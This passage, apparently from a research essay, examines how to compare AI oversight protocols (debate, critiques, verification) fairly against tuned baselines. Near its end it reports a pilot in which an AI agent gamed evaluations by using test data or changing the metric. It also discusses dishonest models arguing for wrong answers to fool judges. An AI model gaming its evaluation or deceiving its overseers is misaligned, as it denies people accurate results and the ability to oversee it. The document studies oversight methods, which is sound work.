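*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the opposite result. Revision beat voting in 43 of 45 configurations at equal token limits. With six attempts at each of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% by revising and 30.0% by voting. However, each attempt was limited to 4,096 tokens, and a tight limit favours attempts that can build on earlier work, as it did in one of the debate experiments. With six attempts at science questions, which probably need less room, revision led by only 1 to 3 points for four of the five models. Much of the large gain in mathematics may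 therefore come from more space to finish a solution.

The benefit of revision also depends on which answers a model leaves alone. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, five models without extended reasoning improved 233 answers by revising them and made 342 worse. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained to revise selectively were more accurate than models that revised more often.

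### Repairing an answer or starting again

In an early test of revision against fresh attempts, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had a model revise its summaries with and without a critique (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Revising with a critique beat revising without one only if the model first wrote several critiques and kept the one it rated most helpful. That took about as much computation as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, which worked about equally well. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better than either.

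Programming offers a stronger test, because a computer can run each program and return an error message. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, had models explain why a program had failed its tests and then repair it. In the baseline, the model instead wrote new programs from scratch, up to the same total number. Both arms could run every test to see whether a program worked, so any advantage for repair had to come from its use of the error messages.

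GPT-4's results depended on how the team divided the samples between initial programs and repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh ones. Repair worked better with a varied set of starting programs, because at least one was more likely to be close to correct. These counts leave out the explanations, but the team found the same trends when it counted tokens.

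The quality of the explanation mattered more. Olausson and colleagues asked experienced programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 programs GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time when it was given the programmers' explanations, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. GPT-4's explanations were plainly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, and the programmers' in 7 of 80. The study did not record how long the programmers took, so it is evidence that better critiques help, but not that they are worth the time they take.

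### Checking answers or voting on them

A critic can also choose among finished answers. In generative verification, a model writes out a check of each solution, often several times, and the solution with the best average verdict is chosen. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with a vote over independent answers.

Earlier papers had given both methods the same number of solutions, which leaves out the cost of the checks. If each check is λ times as long as a solution, *S* solutions with *V* checks each cost

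*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*),

measured in solutions. With λ = 2 and 32 checks, each solution costs 65 units. Four checked solutions therefore cost 260 units, about the same as a vote over 260 answers.

Judged by the number of solutions alone, verification seemed more efficient than voting, matching its performance with a quarter as many. Once Singhi and colleagues included the computation used to check the solutions, voting performed better at low budgets. The table shows how much more computation verification needed than voting, first to match voting's best score and then to exceed it by the stated amount.

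| Model and test | To match voting | To beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, competition mathematics (MATH) | 8 times | 128 times, for 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times, for 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times, for 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model), AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times, for 2.5% |

Voting stops improving at around 128 answers on MATH, but a verifier can pick out a right answer even if it appears only once. This is probably why verification helped most on hard problems, where it beat voting by up to 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, a harder test, verification almost doubled Llama 3.1 8B's score, but took 256 times as much computation.

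The gains on MATH are small in absolute terms, since 3.8% of the 128 test problems is about five. The two smaller models also had extra training as verifiers, on checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the correct solutions. Matching computation at test time doesn't correct for this training. Without it, the verifier needed up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same score.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) uses a similar control for critics that judge other critiques. It compares each higher level of critique with a majority vote that takes about the same effort. It also includes a rule that follows the majority of the earlier verdicts, to test whether the new critique adds any analysis.

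### Critiques as help for people

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques help people find flaws. They asked labellers to list everything wrong with a summary, and showed half of them eight model-written critiques. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that another labeller had planted. Labellers with the critiques found 45% of these flaws and unaided labellers found 27%, a difference of about two and a half standard errors. The critiques didn't make labellers much less accurate. With critiques, 71% of the flaws they reported were valid, compared with 73% without.

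Unaided labellers had unlimited time but were given nothing in place of the critiques. The model was trained on critiques written by the same pool of labellers, and most of its critiques pointed out missing content. Giving the unaided labellers a checklist of common flaws, or another person's notes, would have made a stronger baseline.

The unaided reviewers in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) had more support. They were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer planted bugs than CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, other contractors preferred reviews written with CriticGPT's help to unaided reviews in 60% of comparisons.

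McAleese and colleagues think people missed more bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments. A review with more claims is more likely to mention the planted bug, so asking unaided contractors for a minimum number of comments might have narrowed the gap. Longer reviews also contain more false alarms. People working with CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone, but more than people working without it.

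The prompt probably did not disadvantage the comparison critic, ordinary ChatGPT. Both critics used the same one, which the team had adjusted by hand until ChatGPT followed the format and wrote reasonable critiques. But CriticGPT's main results included a search over 28 candidate critiques. When the team gave ChatGPT the same search, its critiques became more thorough but still contained too many false or trivial complaints. The team also trained a version of ChatGPT with a set-up closer to CriticGPT's, and CriticGPT beat that version even when CriticGPT didn't use the search.

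One test of CriticGPT comes close to controlling for a second look. CriticGPT reviewed answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people reread the answer with the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. But the 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT flagged. If it flagged half of all answers, the critiques would have exposed problems in 12% of the total. If it flagged a quarter, they would have exposed problems in 6%, no more than an unaided second look. Some of the benefit may therefore come from showing people where to look.

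In a test of CriticGPT's approach on competition programming, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running them. Critiques made no significant difference. The critic may have been at a disadvantage, because the team had drawn many samples to find a correct program for each problem but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people could check factual claims in AI-written sentences using online research. It compared an unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of an AI assistant's work. On sentences where the assistant was unsure, unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Search results with selected quotations raised this to 73.3% (*p* = 0.023), which is modest evidence given the nine comparisons. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts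 did not help significantly, and neither did showing two opposing arguments.

In a later round with more practised raters, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Unaided accuracy on the whole set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, more than any form of help had added in the earlier comparison. This improvement also affects the study's main result, in which people rated the sentences the AI was unsure about. The combined system scored 91.3% when people saw the quotations and 89.3% when they did not, but the unaided ratings came from the first round, before the raters had practised. With practised, unaided raters, the system scored 90.3%, so about half of the 2-point gain may reflect practice.

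*Confirmation bias* (2025) uses a similarly strong baseline. Both groups could research an AI's claims online, but only one also got research guidance from the AI. This separates the value of the guidance from the value of being able to look things up.

### What another attempt cannot supply

Some critiques contain information that the model or judge could not get by trying again, such as what happened when a program ran or what a newly retrieved document says. The control should have that information too. In Gu and colleagues' programming experiment, some revisions used error messages from failed tests, yet independent attempts still did better. The baseline had test results too, and used them to choose which program to submit.

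A critic can find a counterexample without any outside information. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a formula containing the clause "*g* is false, or *f* is true, or *a* is true". A model proposed values with *g* true and *f* and *a* false, which makes the clause false. A critique that names this clause lets anyone confirm the error in seconds, even if the whole formula is hard to solve.

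Repeated judging with a majority vote may find the same error but still accept the answer, because the judge misses the error in most readings. Suppose a judge notices the failed clause in one reading out of ten. Over nine independent readings, it has a 61% chance of noticing the clause at least once, but less than a 0.1% chance of noticing it in a majority of them. Voting would almost always accept the wrong answer, whereas a single critique that points to the clause would let the judge check it and reject the answer.

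## What would a fair comparison require?

Equal tuning effort could mean that two protocols get the same number of trials, the same budget for trials or the same number of researcher hours. It could also mean that each one is tuned until further trials stop helping. The choice between these definitions can change which protocol performs better in the comparison.

### Four meanings of equal effort

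Suppose a baseline has three settings and debate has twelve, each with a better and a worse option. The baseline scores 80% with every setting right and loses 2 points for each wrong one. Debate scores 84% with every setting right and loses 1.5 points for each wrong one. A debate trial costs four times as much as a baseline trial. A researcher who reads transcripts needs an hour to find the better option for one setting. Half of the unexamined settings are wrong. Assume every trial measures the true score, which keeps selection noise out of the example.

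| What is equal | Baseline | Debate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials (8 random configurations each) | 80.0% | 78.6% | baseline leads by 1.4 points |
| Cost (8 baseline trials, 2 debate trials) | 80.0% | 76.5% | baseline leads by 3.5 |
| Researcher time (6 hours each) | 80.0% | 79.5% | baseline leads by 0.5 |
| Tuning until nothing helps | 80.0% | 84.0% | debate leads by 4.0 |

Eight trials cover all 2³ = 8 configurations of the baseline but only 8 of debate's 2¹² = 4,096. With random search, debate would need about 26 trials to match the baseline.

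The ranking of algorithms that train neural networks also depends on how they are tuned. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tried 100 configurations of each of four algorithms on the nine tasks in AlgoPerf, a benchmark that measures how quickly an algorithm reaches a target score on fixed hardware. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo had the best expected speed. When one configuration had to serve all nine tasks, NAdamW did best, with a speed score of 0.99 against 0.93 for Muon and 0.79 for DiLoCo. With the best configuration for each task, Muon led with 1.97. The number of settings did not predict which algorithm was hardest to tune. NAdamW had three settings and 70% of its configurations failed, while DiLoCo had four and only 1% failed, though these rates also depend on the ranges the team searched.

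Equalizing the cost of tuning suits a claim about which protocol a developer should adopt, because the developer has to pay for the tuning. Equalizing the number of trials is easier to check and leads to much the same result when a trial costs about the same for the protocol and the baseline. Equalizing hours of work suits a claim about how quickly a team can get a protocol working, and it includes debugging, which a count of trials leaves out. But one researcher may achieve far more in an hour than another. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 12 hours and eight graphics cards to improve published scientific models. Claude Opus improved them by 10.4% on average, and by 20.1% when it also had three short documents of advice on how to do research.

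Most debate papers make a different claim, that hearing a critic helps a judge. That claim is about what the protocol can do, so testing it requires tuning both debate and its baseline until their scores level off. Nobody can prove that a search is finished, but a team can stop when, say, the last twenty trials have improved the score on fresh questions by less than the experiment could detect. If debate still scores well below its baseline then, its tuning is probably unfinished, since a judge can always ignore the debaters.

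### A sequence of arms for debate

Equal tuning shows whether debate helps, but not which part of it helps. A team can find that out by building the protocol up in steps, as Elasky and colleagues did with most of the arms below.

| Arm | What the judge reads | Compare with | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | the problem | guessing | the judge already knows the answer |
| Answer only | a stronger model's solution | judge alone | seeing the solution is enough |
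| Answer with its author's defence | the solution and an argument for it | answer only | the argument informs the judge, or misleads it |
| Two independent defences | two solutions, each with a defence, by models that have not seen each other's work | answer with its author's defence | any second opinion would do |
| One critique | the solution and another model's assessment of it | answer only | examining the solution exposes its errors |
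| Full debate | the solution, the critique and replies from both sides | one critique | the exchange adds something |

Every arm of the comparison should end in the same kind of verdict, such as whether a given solution is right. When the judge works alone, software can produce that verdict by comparing the judge's answer with the proposed one.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes the arm with two independent defences. Debate did better than that arm, with one exception. But the comparison covered only questions on which exactly one of the two models was right, which a team can identify only with the answer key. In real use, both models will sometimes be wrong, so results for those questions matter too. The paper also tested a protocol in which the models cooperate to resolve their disagreement. An arm like this tests whether competition is necessary,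 and here it beat debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

Another useful arm would give the judge the critic's verdict but not its reasons, to test whether the judge is simply deferring to a better model.

### Controls for length and computation

Whatever its content, a critique makes the judge's prompt longer and may make the judge more suspicious. To test for these effects, a team can replace each critique with one of equal length about a different problem, similar to the noise condition for multi-agent debate. Length can have a large effect. When *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), a study of how alike Reddit comments had become, replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, the random comments reproduced 81% of an apparent difference between groups. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) recommends a random-text control as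 standard for studies of how worked examples change a model's internal representations, and notes that the control adds very little computation.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) ran a similar control with model judges. The judges were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 45.8% with an empty one and 47.9% with a real one. Neither gain was statistically significant. The judges' average confidence rose from 3.81 with no explanation to 3.90 with an empty one and 3.95 with a real one.

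The irrelevant-text arm should keep the prompt written for real critiques. If the team tuned that arm's prompt separately, tuning could produce a prompt telling the judge to ignore the extra text, which would make the arm equivalent to the answer-only arm. Even with the original prompt, a judge may dismiss a critique that is obviously about something else, so a stricter control is a general warning that fits any solution, such as "check the smallest inputs". If the warning worked as well as the critique, the critique's benefit would come from prompting the judge to take more care, not from identifying a particular flaw.

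A team that wants to match token use must decide which tokens to count. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiment, debate and nine votes matched on generated tokens but not on total tokens, so a report should give both figures. Raising a single model's token limit does not equalise computation either. When Bertalanič and Fortuna gave one agent ten times the usual limit, every model stopped before reaching it. A better control has the judge read the same solution enough times to match debate's total tokens, then averages the verdicts.

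### Rules for tuning

A fair comparison should state which settings can be tried when tuning the protocol and the baseline. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, which introduced AlgoPerf, that the tuning procedure, including the range of settings, is part of the method. They tuned the optimiser AdamW over a narrow search space and a broad one that contained it. The learning rate could vary 25-fold in the narrow space and 4,000-fold in the broad one. With 20 trials, the narrow space gave better results on all eight tasks, including an error of 22.0% against 23.6% on one image classifier. Both ranges looked reasonable in advance, so a team could weaken a baseline by giving it a search space too wide for the number of trials.

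Each arm also needs to be tuned for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues trained one image classifier with two schedules, one 20% shorter than the other, and the median errors were almost the same, at 22.7% and 22.6%. Researchers who want the lowest error will choose a long schedule, and a rival could then claim a speedup just by choosing a shorter one. In oversight, a team can tune the arguing models' prompts either to persuade the judge or to make its verdicts accurate, and a consultant tuned to persuade may make the judge less accurate.

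Tuning and test questions must be separate. *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization* (2026) tunes the prompts for multi-agent debate on 100 questions per dataset and scores them on a larger set not used in the search. AlgoPerf goes further by testing each algorithm on slightly altered tasks, which the organisers draw at random after the entries are final. An oversight team could hold back a whole subject or a new pair of models until it has frozen its prompts. Testing on unseen material is important because people need oversight most on questions they can't answer themselves, and those questions can't be used for tuning.

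Using the same automatic prompt optimiser for every arm may still leave some of them untuned. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six optimisers with a limit of 250 calls to the model under test. One of them, GEPA, returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86% of 105 runs. It begins with a check on up to 300 questions, which can use all 250 calls. On one model, GEPA's score stayed between 59% and 60% from 100 to 300 calls, then rose to 64.3% at 350. On another, the team's own optimiser led by 4.5 points at 250 calls, but GEPA matched that score with 1,000.

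Giving debate and its baseline the same number of model calls for tuning could put debate at a large disadvantage. If a debate takes seven calls per question and a direct verdict takes one, a single check on 300 questions takes 2,100 calls for debate and 300 for the baseline. With a limit of 1,000 calls, the optimiser could improve the baseline and leave debate's prompts unchanged. The limit should be high enough to test new prompts for every arm, and researchers should report how often the search returned the prompt it started with.

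The results of a prompt search also vary from run to run. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) gave GEPA 16,700 calls on a question-answering test, the same number the paper's own method used. Three GEPA runs scored 56.7%, 41.3% and 40.2%. The paper's method beat the best run by 7.7 points and the average by 18.3. It also started from a prompt that GEPA had already tuned with 600 calls, so both arms included some GEPA tuning.

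People who want the baseline to win should tune it. AlgoPerf encourages this by running a competition in which entrants choose the search spaces for their own algorithms. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports that the organisers also tuned a separate baseline for each of the competition's two divisions. In the division that allowed tuning trials, five entries beat the baseline and the winner trained networks about 28% faster than it, so an algorithm can still show a real gain under these rules. Only one entry beat the baseline in the other division.

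In a study of debate, a second team or a sceptical colleague could tune the baseline. Reusing debate's prompts is not enough. Kenton and colleagues left references to the absent critic in the prompts for their single-model baseline, and someone who wanted that baseline to succeed would probably have removed them.

A method can also perform well for reasons unrelated to its new component. A version of AdEMAMix, an optimiser that adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, came second on AlgoPerf's 2026 leaderboard. The entry phased in this average over 500,000 steps, but the tasks lasted at most about 113,000, so it was effectively well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the new average came twelfth out of thirteen. Debate papers could similarly check whether the critique matters by reporting how often it changes the judge's verdict.

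When a protocol involves training, the baseline needs training too. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a single model with the same optimiser and data as a system that moderates multi-agent debates. The single model improved on some tests but scored below the debate system, although a vote over several of its answers would have been a stronger baseline. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained its debate model for 125 steps and its baseline for 200. The debate-trained model still did better in debates, so extra training does not explain its lead there, but debates favour a model trained on them.

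### How much can tuning alone achieve?

Another way to check a claimed gain is to use the new method's whole budget to tune the old one. Zhong and colleagues did this for six of their scientific tasks. In the main experiment, Claude Opus could change anything about the published model. In the tuning-only version, it had the same 12 hours and eight graphics cards but could only search over existing settings. The table shows the improvement over the published model.

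| Task | Any change (average of four runs) | Tuning only | Tuning of the published model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval (genomics) | 6.1% | 2.7% | fixed settings |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | 7.5% | 3.5% | fixed settings |
| ATAT (astronomy) | 0.5% | 0.2% | tuned on validation data |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | 11.6% | 1.4% | systematic search |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 45.9% | 4.3% | systematic search |
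| PFDelta (power grids) | 47.9% | 4.6% | systematic search |

Tuning recovered almost half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, where the original researchers had used fixed settings, but only 9–12% on the three tasks where they had searched for settings systematically. Six tasks are too few to establish a rule, and Zhong and colleagues give only one tuning-only result per task. Still, the pattern is what we would expect if part of a reported gain comes from under-tuned baselines.

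In a debate experiment, an agent could get the same budget to improve the answer-only arm without adding a critic. The experimenters would have to keep the test questions away from the agent. In a pilot study, Zhong and colleagues let an agent work on 12 tasks in their original code, and it gamed the evaluation on 5 of them, for example by using test data or changing the metric. After they moved the test data and scoring out of the agents' reach, their audits found no gaming.

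### A worked example

In an invented example, a team reports that debate helps a weak judge assess a stronger model's solutions, half of which are right. The team measures the judge's accuracy, using 500 questions for tuning and 2,000 for testing. It spent 60 hours on debate and tried 40 configurations, but ran each baseline once. It then gives every main arm 40 configurations and 60 hours of tuning each, with sceptics in charge of the baselines.

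| Arm | Tokens per question | Effort in the first report | First score | Score after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 2,000 | 1 configuration, 2 hours | 61% | 64% |
| Answer only | 3,000 | 1 configuration, 2 hours | 68% | 73% |
| Answer with its author's defence | 4,000 | 1 configuration, 2 hours | 69% | 73% |
| Two independent defences | 7,000 | not run | | 74% |
| One critique | 5,000 | not run | | 79% |
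| Full debate | 9,000 | 40 configurations, 60 hours | 80% | 80% |
| Irrelevant critique (prompt from "one critique") | 5,000 | not run | | 71% |
| Answer only, average of four readings | 9,000 | not run | | 75% |

The first report would have shown an 11-point gain for debate over an answer with a defence. After equal tuning, the gain is 7 points. Debate's gain over four readings of the answer, which use as many tokens as debate, is 5 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so these gains are probably real.

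Debate's 1-point lead over a single critique is within the margin of error. The critique uses fewer tokens than the four readings and still beats them by 4 points. The irrelevant critique lowers the score, so extra length does not explain the benefit. The team could claim that one critique helps, but it would have no good evidence that the rest of the debate does.

The result should also include scores for smaller budgets. The next table gives the expected test score of the configuration that did best on the tuning questions.

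| Configurations tried | Answer with its author's defence | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 74% | 72% |
| 5 | 71% | 77% | 76% |
| 20 | 73% | 79% | 79% |
| 40 | 73% | 79% | 80% |

A developer who can run only five trials should choose the single critique. Debate's score is still rising at 40 trials, so more tuning might produce a clear lead. The baseline stopped improving after 20, so it probably has little left to gain.

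### Cost and unfinished methods

Equal tuning takes a lot of compute. AlgoPerf's original rules allowed 20 trials per round of tuning, but the competition used five. Scoring the entries still took 4,270 training runs and about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics cards each.

Experiments that only prompt models are much cheaper. In the invented example, tuning the six main arms takes 500 × 40 × 30,000 = 600 million tokens, or $1,200 at an assumed price of $2 per million. The larger burden is about 300 extra hours of work. A team could avoid most of that work by tuning only debate and the two or three arms that decide its main claim. If that is still too much work, it can publish its questions, transcripts and prompts so that others can tune the baselines later, as Lin did for search. It should then claim only that a tuned debate beat an untuned baseline.

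The methods may also differ in maturity, since 60 hours of work on a new protocol cannot match the years behind a popular baseline. Dahl and colleagues argue that such hidden effort does little harm if the method also works on new tasks, which is one reason AlgoPerf includes altered tasks. A fair comparison for debate would therefore test every arm on an unfamiliar task and report which arms use a judge that already had relevant training.

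A strict comparison could lead researchers to abandon a good idea too early. AlgoPerf's 2026 results include two versions of Muon, which scored 0.28 and 0.42. The faster version used better settings and divided its calculations among the graphics cards, and Kasimbeg and colleagues found that the settings accounted for most of the difference. Anyone who saw only the slower version would have underestimated Muon. AdEMAMix came twelfth overall with its new mechanism, but on the language-modelling task it reached the target in 27% of the time allowed, compared with 38% for the baseline.

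These cases are good reasons to publish early results and keep working on a method that loses its first comparison, but they don't justify leaving the baseline untuned. A first paper can show that debate works at all, or that its score is still rising with more trials, without claiming that it beats the alternatives.

Automated tuning can also favour one arm, because an optimiser built for single prompts may handle a judge's instructions well and a debate with several roles badly. Liu and colleagues found that the second-best optimiser changed from one model to another, so no single choice of optimiser is neutral. A team could divide each arm's budget between two optimisers and some manual work, then keep whichever result does best on the tuning questions.

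### Is today's best baseline the right rival?

Oversight is meant to work on future models that may try to deceive their judges, but tuning a baseline on today's mostly honest models could produce a judge that simply trusts them, as in the OpenTrust example.

Suppose a tuned baseline judge accepts 98% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, while a debate judge accepts 92% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time, the baseline judge is slightly more accurate, by 90.2% to 89.8%. If the model is right half the time, the debate judge is more accurate, by 81% to 59%. The baseline judge leads only when the model is right more than about 89% of the time.

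This is a sound objection to ranking protocols by their average accuracy on today's models. But it does not justify an untuned baseline, because a prompt that encouraged suspicion might also have made the baseline judge much better at rejecting wrong answers. The team can instead change the test for every arm by including models that argue for wrong answers, tuning each judge on the same mixture of honest and dishonest arguments, and reporting accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. Debate needs this too, since tuning on honest models could make its judge just as trusting.

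Testing against dishonest models also requires attacking each protocol with equal effort. Khan and colleagues did some of this for consultancy by writing a separate prompt for a model that checked whether a critique would help the consultant improve its argument, even when the assigned answer was wrong. If a team searches hard for arguments that fool the judge in consultancy but uses the first dishonest debater it tries, debate will look safer than it is. Each protocol should therefore have its own attackers, with the same budget and a reward for making the judge accept wrong answers.

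Even then, a model told to lie today may be a worse liar than a future model with its own reasons to deceive, so a protocol that passes this test may still be unsafe. A protocol that fails will probably fail against better liars too.
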